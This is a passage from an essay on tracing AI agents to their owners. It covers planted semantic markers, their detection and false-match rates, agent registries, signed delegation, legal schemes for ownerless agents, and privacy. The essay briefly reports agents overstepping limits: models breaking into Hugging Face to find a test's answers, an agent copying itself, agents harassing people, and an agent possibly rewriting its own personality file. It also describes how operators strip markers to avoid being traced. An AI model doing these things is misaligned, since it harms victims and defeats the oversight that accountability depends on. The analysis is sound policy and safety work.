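The simplest marker is an unusual piece of text, such as an invented reference code in an email to a support desk, which the vendor then searches for exactly. In Chocron and colleagues' tests, this worked every time the code reached the model, and the search took little computing power. But a code may not reach the model, even when nobody is hiding anything. A voice agent's speech recognition may mishear it, or a browsing agent may leave it out when summarising a page. When a language model condensed web pages first, the best-placed codes still reached the agent's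 model more than 60 per cent of the time.

Markers made of exact text are too fragile to use against an operator who expects them. Against such operators, the researchers use markers based on meaning, such as a caller's mood, the topic he keeps returning to, or the purpose and layout of a web page. The agent needs this information to do its job, so stripping it out makes the agent perform worse.

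One such property identifies nobody, because plenty of callers are angry. The authority therefore draws several properties at random from a long list, keeps the choice secret from the operator, and asks the vendor for sessions that contain most of them. Suppose each property turns up by chance in a fifth of ordinary sessions, and the authority plants five. If the properties occurred independently, the chance that an ordinary session contains at least four of them would be

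5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7 per cent. Real properties tend to occur together, and the software that detects them makes mistakes, so the measured rates were mostly higher.

### Detection rates and false matches

The researchers tried the method in three settings. The first used 200,000 artificial conversations of the kind a scam or customer-service agent might have. The second used real web pages, 10,000 of which they marked. In the third, an AI agent attempted 15 hacking exercises on websites they had built and marked. The table gives results with five planted properties, of which a vendor had to find at least three in a conversation and at least four in the other two settings.

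| Setting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Marked sessions found | Found when the operator knew the list of possible properties and tried to remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1.5% | 96.4% | 19.2% |
| Web pages | 10.6% | 96.9% | 93.9% |
| Hacking exercises | 3.6% | 96.4% | 71.4% |

Web pages held up best because a page repeats its purpose in its headings, menus and text, whereas a conversation is short and may show each property only once. Planting nine properties instead of five raised the share of marked conversations the vendor found to 84.7 per cent, despite the same interference. The interference also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers from the messages the agent received. In a run of the hacking exercises with six properties, it cut the agent's success rate from 39 per cent to 17 per cent.

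These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more data, and the researchers did not compare them at equal length. They had only 150 unmarked hacking sessions on which to measure false matches. They also ran all the tests in the laboratory, and a large vendor's customers are more varied than a set of artificial conversations.

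The false matches matter more than the detection rates. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 conversations during the chosen span, and one of them belongs to a scammer's agent. At a false-match rate of 1.5 per cent, the vendor gets about 150 unrelated conversations along with the scammer's. The strictest setting reported for conversations, with nine properties planted and six required, lowers the rate to 0.2 per cent. That still leaves about 20 unrelated conversations, and it misses the scammer about a fifth of the time.

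Marking the same agent twice, with a fresh random choice each time, should reduce the number of innocent sessions that match. If the errors were independent, the expected number of innocent sessions matching both times would be 10,000 × 0.002², or 0.04, and the scammer would have about a 62 per cent chance of matching both times. Chocron and colleagues did not test this, and the errors may not be independent, because some conversations may always match.

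### A match is not yet a culprit

An exact code almost never matches by accident, but a match shows only that a session read the marked text. If the authority puts a code on a public web page, a search company's agent or a curious stranger's may read it in the same minute as the suspect's. The vendor therefore has to check whether the matching session also sent the threat or broke into the server, which it should usually be able to tell from its logs.

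Even a correct match identifies only an account, and the account's owner may be a victim. When Wiz examined Moltbook, it found that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database, which held the access keys of all 1.5 million agents. Some private messages also contained customers' keys for OpenAI's models. Moltbook fixed the flaws after Wiz reported them. A thief with such a key could run an agent on somebody else's account. A marker would then lead investigators to the wrong person, and they would still have to work out who was responsible for the agent.

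Some agents have no vendor, because their operators run open-weight models on their own machines. Chocron and colleagues do not cover these agents. They argue that hosted models are stronger and easier to use, so even criminals prefer them. They mention a single attacker who used Claude Code and an OpenAI model to break into several Mexican government bodies, and the Chinese campaign of 2025 also used Claude. This is good evidence about recent attackers, but the reports come from vendors, so attacks using privately run models are less likely to come to light. If open-weight models become good enough for attackers' purposes, the method will mostly catch careless operators.

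The method also depends on vendors being honest. A company in a country that shelters the attacker can ignore the request, or search its logs and say it found nothing. The authority cannot tell whether that answer is true, so it should never treat the lack of a match as evidence that an agent used a private model.

These gaps matter less for accidents, because an operator who means no harm has no reason to hide. Chocron and colleagues imagine a company that tells an agent to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that guilt-inducing messages work well and ends up harassing customers. A marker would let the vendor warn the company without anyone having to prove that the harassment was intended.

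### Labels, registers and signatures

Planted markers can identify an agent's owner after something has gone wrong. Other proposals would attach the owner's identity to the agent from the start. An agent identifier is a label that an agent shows to the websites and people it deals with, and a registry records whom each label belongs to. Anyone can copy a label, so a stronger version, called signed delegation, adds a digital signature. The owner uses a secret key to sign a statement of what the agent may do, and a website can check the signature but cannot forge it. The website can then see who authorised the agent and whether the agent is exceeding its permission.

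The victims in 2026 had no general system for tracing an AI agent to its owner. Chocron and colleagues note that Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to step in. Narrower systems exist, such as the account records that model vendors keep and the codes on orders at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

Moltbook is the nearest thing to a public register of agents. Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed to buy it in March 2026. A Meta executive told colleagues that it provided "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook*. Meta's official statement, quoted in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, called it only an "always-on directory". Wiz's findings a few weeks earlier suggest that verification was the weak part. Registration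 is also voluntary, so people who plan to misuse an agent will not register it.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, want the law to require more. They call tying each AI action to a human "thin identity", and compare it with the rules that make banks check their customers' identities. They begin with an invented case set in 2030, in which a man lets an AI assistant improve his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which bring in agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of these agents has used a defence contractor's network. Several of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

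They propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people own and AI agents run. Each company would have a secure digital certificate, and a contract or payment would count legally as the company's act only if it carried that certificate. The law would require identifiable human owners, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. An agent in charge could give other agents limited permissions, so a chain of delegation would always lead back to an owner.

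Arbel and colleagues also hope that such companies would let the law influence the agents directly. They reason that an agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal, so agents running a company would guard its assets, share control only with agents that had the same goals, and avoid causing harm that led to damages. This is plausible for an agent that runs a business for years, but less convincing for the models that broke into Hugging Face, which were looking for the answers to a single test and might have had no use for money afterwards.

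The scheme works best for acts that need legal recognition, such as borrowing or selling. An agent needs no certificate to publish an insulting blog post or guess a password. MJ Rathbun's operator could have run it without a company, unless GitHub and the model vendors had refused to deal with agents that lacked one. Shambaugh calls for something similar, with rules on agent identification and operator liability that platforms would have to enforce.

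Records of an agent's instructions could help show who wrote them. A register could have named MJ Rathbun's operator, but it could not have shown who wrote "Don't stand down" in the agent's personality file. A dated history of the file, which Shambaugh asked for, might have. If the operator wrote the line, they primed the agent for a fight, whereas if the agent added it, the failure was letting it rewrite its own character unsupervised.

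### Agents that nobody owns

MJ Rathbun had an owner who kept quiet. An agent is harder to trace when its owner has lost track of it or deliberately abandoned it. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) gives the example of an automated newsletter that collects articles, sends them to subscribers, takes payments and pays its own bills. It could keep running even if the record of who owned it disappeared. The economist Tyler Cowen pointed out in 2023 that people might deliberately renounce their AI systems so they could benefit from the work without paying tax on it.

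Fagan thinks ordinary property law can deal with this. If investigators can trace an agent to its source, the source's owner would own the agent, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. If one agent makes another, the first agent's owner would own the second, even without having asked for it. The same rule would give a person ownership of an untraceable agent that runs on a server only they use.

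If an untraceable agent runs on rented machines in a large data centre, Fagan would give ownership to the first party to get decrypted access and take custody of it, as with abandoned goods. The new owner would pay the agent's taxes and have a reason to keep it useful. If nobody wants an agent because it is harmful or worthless, the government or a charity could offer a bounty for capturing it.

This approach handles future damage better than past damage. Few people would claim an agent if they had to pay for damage it had already done. But if they didn't have to, the victims would still have nobody to sue, and the person who released the agent would no longer be responsible for it. A bounty might also tempt people to release agents so that their friends could catch them. Someone who takes over a running agent may be wrong that it has no owner, and the capture would then look a lot like hacking.

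### Anonymity and privacy

Searching the logs for a marker means searching other customers' conversations too. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and employers, and they may reasonably object if an outside body can have those conversations scanned.

Chocron and colleagues reply that the search covers a short span of time and happens inside the vendor, which already holds the logs, and that the authority sees nothing from unrelated sessions. Under their scheme, the vendor accepts requests only from approved bodies with a legitimate reason, limits how many they can make and keeps a record for auditors. It also reviews any match through its abuse or legal process before anyone acts on it. Most important, nobody has to register in advance or reveal an identity to every website, so ordinary users lose much less privacy than they would under a universal register.

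These are good safeguards if the vendors and the approved bodies follow them, but two features of the design are more worrying. The list of possible authorities is broad and includes infrastructure companies and platforms as well as the police. The vendor also keeps each request secret from the operator. That makes sense during an investigation, but if the search matches the wrong customer, that customer might lose an account without learning why. A duty to tell people afterwards, and a way to appeal, would barely hinder investigators.

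A register of agents could leak. Moltbook exposed more than 35,000 email addresses along with the agents' keys, and a national register would hold far more. It would also deter some people with honest reasons for staying anonymous, such as an employee who uses an agent to publish evidence against her company. The register could keep names sealed until a court asked for them, but that would protect her only from people who cannot get a court order or break into the register.

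Stopping an agent often doesn't require knowing its owner's name. A vendor can suspend an account, as a chess site does, without telling the victim or the public who owned it. Compensation and criminal charges do require a name, so it makes sense to demand stronger evidence before a vendor reveals an identity than before it pauses an agent. Shambaugh made a similar distinction. He asked the operator to shut MJ Rathbun down, but he kept the clues he had found about the operator's location and background private because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.
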